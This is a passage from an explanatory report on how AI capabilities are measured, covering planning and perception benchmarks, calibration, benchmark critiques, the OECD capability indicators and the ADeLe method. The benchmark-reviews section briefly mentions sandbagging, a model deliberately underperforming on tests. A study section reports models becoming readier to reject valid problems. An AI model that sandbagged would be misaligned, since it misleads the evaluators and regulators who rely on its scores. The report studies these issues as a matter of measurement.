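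Scores also fall when the system has to discover which actions exist. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), models must find and combine tools from a very large collection. Accuracy was 77.06% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 51.9% for GPT-5.4 and 3.07% for the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini.

A single planning score may also combine two abilities. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave open models of up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions from a benchmark called ACPBench-Hard. Some questions were about a single step, such as whether an action is possible now. Others were about the whole problem, such as whether a state can ever be reached. The answers fitted best with a version of item response theory in which each ability gives its own probability of success and the model multiplies them:

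$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_1 - b_1)}} \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_2 - b_2)}}$$

A system with a 90% chance of success on the single-step factor and 30% on the whole-problem factor succeeds only 27% of the time, and perfect single-step performance would raise that only to 30%. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the single-step ability, but the whole-problem ability stayed almost flat. The evidence for two abilities is moderate, because adding the second raised the accuracy of predictions on unseen answers only from 84.7% to 86.1%. It is unclear whether the split persists in the largest models.

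### Perception

Perception is the ability to extract and process sensory information, which for current systems mostly means images, video and sound. Typical tests pair an image, video or audio clip with a multiple-choice question. MMMU-Pro has university-level questions about charts, diagrams and photographs, with up to ten options. Video-MME has four-option questions on 900 videos that last from 11 seconds to an hour. MMAU covers speech, music and environmental sounds. The main score on each is the percentage of correct answers.

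The obvious check is to remove the file and ask again, as *MIRAGE* did. To allow for lucky guesses, it is better to subtract the chance score from both results before comparing them:

$$R = \frac{\text{score without image} - \text{chance}}{\text{score with image} - \text{chance}}$$

If a model scores 70% on a four-option test with the images and 49% without them, it keeps 70% of its raw accuracy. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores gives an $R$ of 24/45, or 53%, so a little over half of its above-chance score did not depend on the images. The remaining 47% is a better estimate of what the images contributed, though some of it may not be due to perception, since many items also require specialist knowledge.

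MMMU-Pro excludes questions that text-only models could answer without the images. A later model that knows more, or has a better sense of how examiners write wrong options, may still answer some of the remaining questions without the images, so each new model has to be tested that way too.

Removing the file altogether is also too lenient a check for video and speech, because a model might be able to answer a question about a film from one frame, or a question about a recorded conversation from the words alone. To test whether a model follows movement, an evaluator should compare its score on the full video with its score on a single frame. To test whether it hears tone of voice, the comparison should be between the recording and a transcript.

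Even a clean score on such tests covers only part of perception, because diagrams in exam questions usually leave out the clutter of real scenes. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out that systems that otherwise look highly capable remain fragile at perceiving and acting in natural, visually complex surroundings.

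### Metacognition

Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) adds the condition that monitoring counts as metacognitive only if the system can use the result to guide what it does next. A model that reports 20% confidence and then acts as if it were certain would not meet this condition.

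On monitoring, *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes confidence judgements as the link between accuracy and confidence. That link can be measured in two quite different ways.

*Calibration* means that stated confidence matches accuracy. Of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts $N$ answers into groups by confidence and averages the mismatch:

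$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. Zero is perfect.

*Discrimination* means that confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

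$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Here 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

Suppose models C and D each answer ten questions and get six right. Model C gives 60% confidence every time. Model D gives 95% on its six right answers and 90% on its four wrong ones.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 6 right answers | 60% | 95% |
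| Confidence on the 4 wrong answers | 60% | 90% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.39 |
| Discrimination | 0.5 | 1 |

Model C is perfectly calibrated because its confidence and accuracy are both 60%. But its confidence is tied in all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so it doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Model D is very overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.39, but a user who accepts only its 95% answers will accept no wrong answers on this set. Calibration error also depends on how the evaluator groups the answers. If all ten of D's answers go into one group running from 90% to 100%, the error becomes 0.33.

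Which model is better depends on the use. An insurer estimating how many of a thousand answers will be wrong needs calibration, while a doctor deciding which answer to check needs discrimination. Model D's fault is easier to fix because testers can relabel its confidence levels after enough testing, whereas no relabelling will separate Model C's right answers from its wrong ones. Discrimination becomes hard to estimate as models improve, because a model that gets 95 of 100 questions right leaves only five wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

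Other tests measure whether a system declines an impossible task. MathArena's BrokenArXiv benchmark asks models to try to prove false mathematical claims. A judge model sorts the responses, and any that treats the claim as proved scores zero. On the August 2026 edition, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement. It also labelled all its wrong ArXivMath answers as guesses. A model that labelled every answer a guess would do equally well on that measure, so the ArXivMath result needs to be compared with the share of correct answers labelled as guesses.

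Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, guarded against this by writing 30 mechanics problems, making an impossible version of each by changing a given value or assumption, and scoring solving and rejecting separately. When not warned that a problem might be flawed, three recent models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies. The researchers later retested four models from one provider, replacing the reply option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for an explanation of the defect. Rejection rose significantly in three of the models, but success on the valid problems fell in three. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from a greater readiness to reject any problem, which is a propensity, rather than from a better ability to recognize impossible ones.

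The agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested had the opposite bias. They recognised unsolvable planning tasks in under 10% of episodes and almost never gave up on solvable ones.

### Reviews of the field

Bean and colleagues chose the 445 benchmarks in their review from 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, a language model cut these to 522, and the expert reviewers made the final selection.

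They also found weak links between benchmark tasks and real-world tasks. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query. At least 27% included some items chosen because they were easy to obtain, and 38.2% reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Only 35.2% compared their results with those from another benchmark of a similar ability.

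These figures describe what benchmark designers did and reported. They don't give the share of benchmarks that are invalid, because a good test can be poorly documented. In their worked example, the reviewers judge the benchmark GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics. They object mainly when people treat it as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 that criticise AI benchmarks. The researchers, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre but write in their own name, started from well-cited critical papers and followed citations in both directions. They sorted the criticisms into nine groups. The problems include poor documentation, biased datasets, gaming of results, and a commercial race for top scores. They also discuss *sandbagging*,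 in which a model underperforms on a test. This is a particular concern for anyone who would treat a low score as reassuring.

The review included only work whose main purpose was to criticise benchmarks, so it can show what may go wrong but not how often. It concludes that regulators should examine benchmarks as closely as the models. That seems right, but regulators must still find out which of the nine problems affect the test at hand.

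### Leaked questions and saturated tests

Contamination can spoil a test of any of the five abilities, even when nobody cheats. Developers train models on huge collections of web text, which are likely to include any public benchmark. Bean and colleagues describe a subtler form. If a field spends years choosing the methods that do best on one benchmark, those methods end up fitted to its particular questions, even if no model has seen the questions. Tests borrowed from psychology are especially vulnerable because, as Prunty and colleagues note, they are usually small and the training data probably contain them or something very similar.

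There are several defences, each with a cost:

- **Secret items.** The DeepMind researchers recommend keeping test questions private. Outsiders then cannot inspect the questions for errors, unless an independent party gets access.
- **New items.** MathArena issues a new edition of ArXivMath each month and retires it after three. An edition costs about $100 in model fees and a day of human checking, and even so the team skipped July 2026 for lack of money.
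- **Generated items.** A program can produce endless new planning tasks, as Corrêa and colleagues did. That prevents a model from memorising the answers, though not from learning the type of problem.
- **Marked items.** Bean and colleagues suggest putting a distinctive string of characters in the test files, so that developers can filter them out and others can check whether they did. It works only if copies of the questions keep the string.

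MathArena's records also allow a direct check for leakage, which should make a model score higher on editions published before its release than on later ones. According to Dekoninck and colleagues, the two scores are almost always very close. This is good evidence that leakage is not inflating ArXivMath scores, but it does not carry over to benchmarks that have been online for years.

Benchmarks can also become *saturated*, meaning that the leading systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. If two models score 97% and 98% on 200 questions, the gap is two questions, and a couple of errors in the answer key could reverse it. MathArena has replaced its competition problems with research questions, which it made harder in August 2026. Replacing old items keeps the test informative, but 80% this year and 80% next year may then reflect different abilities.

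### When rankings agree

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that these flaws matter less than they seem to, because different tests tend to rank models in much the same order. If a dozen tests with different faults all place one model above another, the faults are unlikely to explain the ranking.

The study of 56 benchmarks by Desai and colleagues partly supports this. Model rankings correlated consistently across tests of reasoning, knowledge and other capabilities, and the results held for models released before and after October 2024. Rankings on tests of safety properties, such as bias or refusal, correlated much less.

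But a reasoning test often agreed with a knowledge test as well as it did with another reasoning test. The researchers also tested whether two separate ability estimates predicted individual answers better than a single shared one. Separate estimates improved prediction by 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test and by 0.016 for two reasoning tests, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These results give no reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as different abilities.

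BBQ is classed as a test of social bias but seems to belong with the reasoning tests. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right response is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and accuracy rankings on BBQ correlate more strongly with those on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests.

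As with the general factor, model size may account for much of the agreement, since the open models in the sample ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Buyers and regulators more often compare a few leading models, whose ranking could easily change between tests.

Two tests can rank models in the same order but give them very different scores. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on one reasoning test and 50%, 30% and 10% on another. If a legal threshold were set at 60%, all three models would exceed it on the first test and none would on the second.

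## Levels assigned by experts: the OECD indicators

The OECD AI Capability Indicators describe stages of AI progress in words, and experts judge which stage AI has reached. Governments may want to know how far AI has come even in abilities that no standard test measures, such as a robot's ability to notice that a student has stopped paying attention or a program's ability to paint something original.

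The OECD released the indicators in June 2025 as a beta version open to criticism. They cover nine domains: language, problem solving, creativity, vision, social interaction, robotic intelligence, manipulation of objects, metacognition (with critical thinking) and memory (with knowledge and learning). Each domain has a five-level scale. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as keyword search, and level 5 covers everything a human can do in that domain.

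### How the experts built the scales

The OECD worked with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts. The scales have separate authors: 14 people for social interaction, three for vision, two for problem solving and one for memory. Twenty-five researchers reviewed the results in late 2024, some looking at the whole framework and others at a scale in their own field.

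The OECD would have preferred formal tests with comparable results for people and machines. Many domains have no such tests, so the experts used what evidence they could find and filled the gaps with judgement. For vision, where evidence was plentiful, the OECD reports that experts rated 120 applications from a database of more than 600, favouring ones that did their own task fairly reliably. They placed half at level 2, three at level 4 and none at level 5. They also collected ratings of 32 component skills, such as detecting objects and analysing motion, from the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT. Both sets of ratings suggested that level 3 is the highest level at which some systems perform robustly.

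The evidence for other domains was thinner. Creativity has no comprehensive benchmark, so the experts relied on examples of what AI systems had produced. For memory, one expert inferred from the design of AI systems what they could store, retrieve and learn. Vision and memory both received a 3, but readers cannot tell from the number alone that the vision rating draws on 120 applications and the memory rating on an analysis of designs.

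There is still a good case for having experts assign levels. The OECD's *From PISA to AI*, a 2025 blog post, gives the example of OpenAI's o1 scoring 0.893 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. Few people outside the field could say what that score means for the economy, but most could understand a paragraph about the tasks a system handles. Experts can also rate social interaction and creativity now, years before anyone writes good tests for them. Because human abilities change slowly, a scale built around them should stay useful for longer than a benchmark that models saturate within a year or two.

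The descriptions are not always as easy to read as the OECD hopes. On the metacognition scale, the example for level 1 is a robot that cooks vichyssoise for lactose-intolerant guests and must work out whether it can replace the cream and how long the job will take. The example for level 5 is an assistant that finds a file named something like "eclipse" and emails it to Jason. Most readers would probably rank the two tasks the other way round, though the OECD's order may make sense if one counts only the self-monitoring each task needs.

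### "Most aspects" or "all aspects"

The OECD words its rule for placing AI on a scale differently in two places. In the overview of the ratings, it requires a system to have "most aspects" of a level, consistently and reliably, but in the methods chapter it writes that AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects" of the capability up to that level.

The experts placed language models on the border between levels 2 and 3 because the models reasoned poorly, made things up and could not learn dynamically. The models had most of the other features of level 3, so they received a 3. Under the stricter version of the rule, they would have received a 2.

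The OECD may have meant the "all" version to apply to AI systems taken together and the "most" version to any one of them. The methods chapter says that a specific system may lack some aspects, since the scales describe the general state of the art. But this reading still wouldn't justify the language rating, because the experts named no other system that could do what the language models couldn't.

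Level 3 also has two descriptions. The overview requires "advanced logical and social reasoning ability", while the full scale requires only "some forms" of problem solving, logic and social reasoning. A model that reasons unevenly fails the first description but arguably meets the second. The full scale also doesn't require continuous learning until levels 4 and 5; at level 3, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) is enough. On that wording, only the tendency to make things up clearly counts against a level 3 rating, because the level requires reliably correct meanings.

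"Most" also leaves open whether the dimensions count equally. The language scale has six: meaning, forms of input and output, number of languages, knowledge, reasoning, and learning. A model that reached level 3 on all but reasoning and learning would have reached it on most dimensions, four out of six. That count gives reasoning the same weight as the number of languages, but reasoning would matter much more to a lawyer using the model to check English contracts.

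### The ratings of November 2024

The OECD finalised its ratings in November 2024, before the release of reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, so the ratings describe an earlier state of AI.

| Domain | Level | Systems behind the rating | What kept AI from the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o | Weak reasoning, invented information |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning programs and other systems that follow explicit logical rules | Language models could take problems in everyday language but were too brittle |
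| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | No learning from their own feedback, trouble with large changes in lighting and objects |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | Trouble with unfamiliar information and with judging their own knowledge |

Creativity and memory also received a 3, and social interaction, manipulation and robotic intelligence received a 2. The metacognition rating is less certain than it appears in the table, because the OECD puts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at "levels 2-3" in the chapter with the full scales.

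All nine ratings are 2 or 3, which the OECD calls an indirect consequence of how it built the scales. It put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained to be achieved at the upper levels, so current systems tend to fall in the middle. A panel using the same method in 2016 would probably have rated that year's systems 2 or 3 as well. The ratings therefore mean little without the descriptions of the levels.

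The nine ratings also don't describe any one system. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays board games, earned the 3 for creativity, while language models were typically at level 2. In problem solving, *From PISA to AI* puts language models at level 1, below the older planning programs. Two systems at the same level can also have little in common. GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO both received a 2 for social interaction, GPT-4o largely for its memory of a conversation and AIBO for having a body and basic perception. An auditor examining a particular model would learn little from such ratings, and the OECD calls the indicators too broad for evaluating specific applications.

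### Problem solving after 2024

The OECD planned to publish its first update in early 2026. In June 2026 its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed a technical report from November 2025 and a new measure of how exposed jobs are to AI, but no revised ratings. According to the OECD, the technical report explains the methods and responds to early criticism. It also contains a draft scale for consciousness, which the OECD had left out of the beta.

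An update would have to reconsider problem solving in particular. The levels on that scale differ mainly in how much structure the problem has when the system receives it:

- **Level 1:** problems stated in exact terms, such as equations or logical constraints.
- **Level 2:** problems stated in a field's usual technical concepts, including how a situation may change over time.
- **Level 3:** problems described in everyday language, like the word problems in exams, and social or ethical problems that someone has spelled out.
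- **Level 4:** everyday problems and some professional ones, in fields such as medicine and law, that the system has to identify for itself in a complex social setting.
- **Level 5:** unstructured problems that involve several fields and affect one another.

Planning programs were rated at level 2 in 2024, although the description of level 1 already includes planning and scheduling. Language models have since caught up with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more of Corrêa and colleagues' hard planning tasks than a competition-winning planning program did. Its performance fell only slightly when the tasks used random names, so it was much less brittle than earlier language models. In mathematics, the best models can answer most of MathArena's research questions, which are far harder than the exam questions in the description of level 3.

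Under the "most aspects" rule, the best models of 2026 seem to belong at level 3 or higher. The "all aspects" rule would require more evidence, because level 3 also includes inferring people's intentions and making ethical decisions, which planning and mathematics results don't test. Recent models also still have weaknesses on technical problems. In Yang and Wang's tests, for instance, they sometimes failed to reject an impossible mechanics problem.

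Level 4 requires a system to build rapport with users, learn from experience and notice problems in social situations, so further progress in mathematics would not raise the rating. A model that solves research problems and a model that passes a school exam could therefore both be at level 3. The OECD chose this deliberately because it considers common sense and social reasoning the hardest remaining challenges. The scale suits a labour ministry interested in jobs such as nursing and teaching, but a government watching for AI that can do scientific research would need another measure.

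### Whether the experts agree

Expert ratings are more convincing if another panel would have given the same ones. The OECD collected some evidence on this before it built the indicators. In 2016 it asked 11 experts whether AI could answer questions from its Survey of Adult Skills, a test of literacy and numeracy for adults. It reports repeating the exercise in 2021 with 15 experts, adding a facilitated discussion and a five-point scale.

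The 2021 ratings implied that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy and 57–88% in numeracy, according to the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?*. The numeracy range is too wide to show whether AI outperformed just over half of adults or nearly nine in ten. Staneva reports that the experts' numeracy ratings "strongly diverged", partly because they had different systems in mind. Some judged whether a single system could read tables, interpret graphs and process images, while others assumed a separate, specialised system for each kind of question.

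An average does not help when experts disagree because they have different kinds of AI in mind. Suppose eight experts imagine a single system and expect it to answer 30% of the questions, while seven imagine specialised systems and expect 90%. The average of 58% matches no expert's estimate and describes neither kind of AI.

The OECD responded by rewriting the instructions. In March 2022 it asked experts to comment on a clearer description of the task, and in September four specialists in AI and quantitative reasoning rated the numeracy questions again. Clearer instructions should remove at least one cause of disagreement, but the OECD changed the panel at the same time, so any improvement could also have come from having fewer, more specialised raters.

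Rating AI on real work was even harder. In July 2022, 12 experts rated AI on 13 tasks taken from occupational exams, such as moving a paralysed patient or designing a new container lid. Many such tasks are unfamiliar to computer scientists. In a follow-up, the OECD asked the experts to rate AI on the specific capabilities each task required, hoping they would focus less on the details of the job. The indicators later took a similar approach, using capabilities to link AI to work.

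A study outside the OECD puts a number on agreement. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated how far AI could automate various work tasks, with at least two experts per task. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The result was 0.539, so the experts disagreed a little under half as much as random ratings would. The researchers also arranged extra reviews to keep the spread of ratings on each task small, so the first, independent ratings may have agreed less.

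Larger panels can reduce random differences. If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.54, the averages of two separate panels of ten would correlate at about 0.92. This assumes that the raters work independently and answer the same question. Scale authors who discuss their ratings with one another are not fully independent, and the experts on the numeracy panel did not all answer the same question.

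The OECD's overview gives each domain a single level, with no measure of how much the experts disagreed. The OECD planned to start a monthly survey of AI experts in 2026, modelled on a University of Chicago panel of economists. If it publishes the spread of answers along with the majority view, readers will be able to tell whether a rating of 3 had broad support or only a narrow majority.

### Subtracting one level from another

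The OECD also acknowledges that some of its scales compare AI to average people and others to experts. At level 4 of the creativity scale, AI matches the general population, and at level 5 it matches world-class creators. At level 5 of the vision scale, AI matches ordinary human sight. An AI system with average human ability would therefore get a 4 for creativity and a 5 for vision. This does little harm while the scales stay separate, but it becomes a problem when someone adds the scores together.

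In *The OECD AI Exposure Measure* (2026), the OECD compares AI's levels with those an occupation requires and combines the differences into an AI Capability Gap index. A small gap means that AI is close to what the job demands. The OECD had illustrated the idea in 2025 with a teacher who adapts lessons to different students. This requires level 5 in language, level 5 in social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. With AI at levels 3, 2 and 2, the gaps are 2, 3 and 2.

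The results cover about 900 occupations. Office and administrative support has the smallest gap of any major group, at 0.8, according to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*. Production work follows at 2.0, while legal occupations (5.8) and community and social service (6.4) are at the other end. The OECD presents the index as a measure of potential exposure, not a forecast of job losses, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*.

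The simplest total of this kind adds up the shortfalls,

$$G = \sum_{d=1}^{9} \max(0,\ r_d - a_d)$$

where $r_d$ is the level an occupation requires in domain $d$ and $a_d$ is AI's level. Adding shortfalls makes sense only if every step is the same size, within each scale and across all nine. Ordinal levels don't guarantee this, because the step from level 3 to level 4 could be small or enormous.

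Suppose job P requires level 3 in language, problem solving and metacognition, while job Q requires level 4 in language and level 2 in the other two. AI's November 2024 ratings in these abilities are 3, 2 and 2, respectively. Now suppose the upper levels are much harder to reach than the lower ones, and give the five levels the values 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10. These values keep the levels in the same order.

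| | Gap with levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Gap with values 1, 2, 3, 6, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Job P | 2 | 2 |
| Job Q | 1 | 3 |

Job Q is closer to AI in the first column and further away in the second. The level descriptions don't show which column is right. The same problem affects the finding that high exposure would extend to computing, mathematics and finance if AI's cognitive capabilities advanced by one level, because going from 2 to 3 in problem solving may take a very different amount of progress from going from 3 to 4 in language.

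Some comparisons hold however the levels are spaced. If one job requires at least as high a level as another in every domain, its gap is at least as large. A gap of zero also doesn't depend on the spacing, because it only requires AI to reach the job's level in each domain. The arithmetic behind the zero or near-zero gaps for billing clerks and data entry keyers is therefore more trustworthy than the arithmetic behind the ranking of lawyers and social workers.

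Even a gap of zero depends on the AI ratings. If the language rating fell from 3 to 2 under the "all aspects" rule, the simple sum would rise by one point for every job that requires level 3 or higher in language. For office support, that could more than double the gap of 0.8. A higher rating for problem solving would lower the gap for other jobs. If the measure used the published ratings, it described "current" AI as it was about 18 months before the measure appeared in May 2026. The ratings also combine the best systems from different branches of AI, so an employer might need a language model, a planning program and a vision system working together to do a job with a gap of zero.

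## Ability scores calculated from the demands of each task

Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe) assigns levels to test questions, whereas the OECD's experts assign them to AI itself. Once evaluators know how much logic or knowledge each question demands, they can calculate a system's ability from the point where the questions become too hard for it. Zhou and colleagues released the method as a preprint in 2025, and *Nature* published it in 2026.

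### From rubrics to an ability profile

The method has five steps:

1. Experts write a rubric for each of 18 dimensions. It describes levels of demand from 0 (none) to 5 (very high or beyond), with three example questions for each.
2. A language model, GPT-4o in the original study, compares every test item with every rubric and assigns a *demand level*.
3. The system under test answers the items.
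4. For each dimension, the evaluators calculate the system's success rate at each demand level. They set aside items that demand more of another ability than of the one they are measuring.
5. They fit a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates. The *ability score* is the demand level at which the curve passes 50%, and the 18 scores together form the *ability profile*.

The Sally-Anne test from child psychology illustrates the ratings. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child being tested has to say where Sally will look for it. This item might be rated level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

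Setting items aside in step 4 keeps failures from counting against the wrong ability. A physics question may need graduate-level knowledge but only primary-school arithmetic, so a wrong answer is poor evidence of weak arithmetic. However, each curve then uses only part of the data. The curve for Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science is based on 3,785 of the 16,108 items.

Suppose a system answers 71% of items correctly at level 3 and 46% at level 4. A straight line between those points crosses 50% at

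$$3 + \frac{0.71 - 0.50}{0.71 - 0.46} = 3.84$$

A logistic curve through the same two points gives 3.85. The researchers fit their curve to all the levels and set success to zero at a hypothetical level 20, so their score would differ a little.

Fixing the curve at zero success at level 20 matters more for strong systems. Some of them still get over half of the level-5 items right, so their scores are above 5 and are extrapolated. If success is 80% at level 4 and 70% at level 5, extending the logistic curve gives an ability of about 6.6. If success at level 5 is 75% instead, the ability is about 8.8. Fixing the curve at level 20 reduces such swings, but the zero there is assumed rather than measured.

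Evaluators who use item response theory infer an item's difficulty from the test-takers' answers, so they don't need a rubric that could be wrong. But they can't estimate a new item's difficulty until a group of systems has answered it, and the estimates can shift when newer models are added. With ADeLe, evaluators can rate an item that no system has seen, and one system's score doesn't depend on how the others did.

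The score still depends on the mix of items. Suppose a system solves 90% of the level-3 logic items that demand little else, but only 50% of those that also demand level-3 knowledge. Its success rate at level 3 is 70% if the test contains equal numbers of both, and 58% if four in five items also demand the knowledge. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the *Nature* supplement that their curves depend on which demands tend to occur together in the test, although they describe ability in the preprint as unaffected by the distribution of tasks.

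### Fifteen models and 16,108 items

The items come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, mostly from papers at 2024 AI conferences. The researchers excluded benchmarks on which models at GPT-4's level scored 75% or more, to avoid too many trivial items. The items are spread unevenly across the benchmarks. According to *ADeLe v1.0*, the project's website from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 5,631 of them come from the knowledge test MMLU-Pro.

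The 15 models came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and the strongest was OpenAI's o1. Scores for knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logic, quantities, picking out relevant information and modelling other minds, though the result for modelling other minds rests on only about 300 items. In both families where the researchers could compare sizes, the largest model was barely more able than the second largest.

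### Predicting success on new items

If the demand levels capture what makes items hard, they should predict which new items a model will get right. To test this, the researchers trained a separate random forest (a predictor that combines many decision trees) for each model. The inputs were each item's 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard its answer is to guess.

The predictor was tested on new items from tasks in its training data, on tasks left out of that data, and on whole benchmarks left out of it. The scores below measure discrimination, which is how well the predictions separate right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

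| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All demand levels | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| Six of the 19 dimensions | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| One overall difficulty rating by GPT-4o | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Language model fine-tuned on the questions | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Numerical summary of the question's words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

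The fine-tuned model predicted success as well as the demand levels did on familiar tasks, but less well on new ones. It also took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while the random forest took four seconds on a laptop chip. The demand-based predictions were well calibrated. Predicted and actual success differed by about 1 percentage point on average for familiar tasks, 2 for new tasks and 4 for new benchmarks.

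The case for 18 separate dimensions is weaker. On new benchmarks, six dimensions predicted results almost as well as all 18, and a single difficulty rating scored only about 0.05 lower. Zhou and colleagues reply that the most useful dimensions differ between model families, so a shortlist that suits one family could fail for another. That is a fair reason to keep all 18, but most of the predictive power on unfamiliar material seems to come from a rough estimate of an item's difficulty.

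The averages also hide a difference between kinds of model. On new benchmarks, the preprint reports 0.826 for GPT-4o but 0.710 for o1, and the researchers attribute the lower figure to a shortage of items hard enough to challenge reasoning models. The o1 figure is probably the better guide to current leading systems, which resemble o1 more than GPT-4o.

None of these predictions uses the ability scores. The random forest learns directly from demand levels and past answers, whereas someone reading a profile has only the abilities to compare with a task's demands. The researchers tested a formula that does this:

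$$S = \left[\frac{1}{19}\left(g^{r} + \sum_{i=1}^{18} \sigma(a_i - d_i)^{r}\right)\right]^{1/r}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the system's ability on dimension $i$, $d_i$ is the item's demand, and $g$ is the chance of guessing correctly. The exponent $r$ controls how much one weak ability lowers the prediction. The best setting tested, 0.25, scored 0.757, with an average calibration error of 11 percentage points. The study therefore supports the demand ratings more strongly than it supports using the profile for forecasting.

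### What "reasoning" benchmarks demand

Evaluators can also apply the rubrics to a benchmark without testing any model. In the *Nature* supplement, the researchers rated the items in well-known tests that people cite as evidence for or against reasoning in language models.

| Benchmark | Typical reasoning demand | What else makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Low | Little |
| MATH500 | 2–3 | Knowledge of mathematics |
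| GPQA | About 3 | Expert scientific knowledge |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 3–4 | Long and unusual questions |
| USAMO 2025 | 4–5 | Mathematical knowledge, long proofs |

These differences help explain some contradictory headlines. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 model scored close to the maximum on GSM8K. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, it scored 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. The hard OlymMATH problems demand more reasoning than GSM8K does, and the model's ability lies somewhere in between, so someone could cite the first score to argue that it can reason or the last to argue that it can't.

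GPQA's "Diamond" subset is harder than the full set, mainly because it demands more knowledge. Its reasoning demands are slightly lower than the full set's, although developers often report it as a reasoning test.

Some of these verdicts depend on how the rubrics define reasoning. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi when the puzzles get large enough. Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to *volume*, their dimension for how long a task takes, because the reasoning demand stays in the middle levels as the puzzle grows. A critic could answer that carrying out hundreds of dependent steps without a mistake is part of reasoning. The demand ratings cannot settle that dispute, because the rubrics already rate task length separately from reasoning.

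### Hard for people, hard for machines

The rubrics describe difficulty from a human point of view, but their levels mostly track difficulty for AI systems too. Among items where one dimension dominated, higher demand went with lower success on 17 of the 18 dimensions, and the correlation was stronger than 0.25 for 14 of them. The exception was spatial reasoning, for which the collection had few suitable items.

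Demand levels can still be a poor guide to results on individual items. GPT-4o correctly answered a question about the best manual treatment for a cancer patient's back pain, which both it and the human raters had placed at level 5 for applied science. But it failed a question about which post an Estonian politician held after being foreign minister, even though the question was at level 3 for everyday knowledge and included a summary of his career.

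The knowledge levels correspond roughly to stages of education, from primary school to graduate study. A language model could find a fact easy even if few people learn it, because the fact may appear in thousands of documents. The researchers suggest instead that mismatches between an item's rated level and a model's performance come from rating errors or from demands their dimensions miss. They also argue that human ratings are not the final standard, and that a good rubric is understandable to people and predicts success. The rubrics meet these criteria well overall, but the level assigned to any one item is weak evidence.

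### A language model as the rater

Five of the study's authors checked the machine's ratings. They covered 900 item-and-rubric pairs, 50 for each dimension, with three people rating each pair and then discussing any large disagreements. The measure of agreement was

$$r_{WG} = 1 - \frac{\text{observed variance of the ratings}}{\text{variance of random ratings}}$$

where 1 is perfect and the usual standard is 0.7. The humans averaged 0.83 before discussion, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 against their final consensus. Those figures sound better than they are. On a six-level scale, two raters who were always exactly one level apart would score 0.83.

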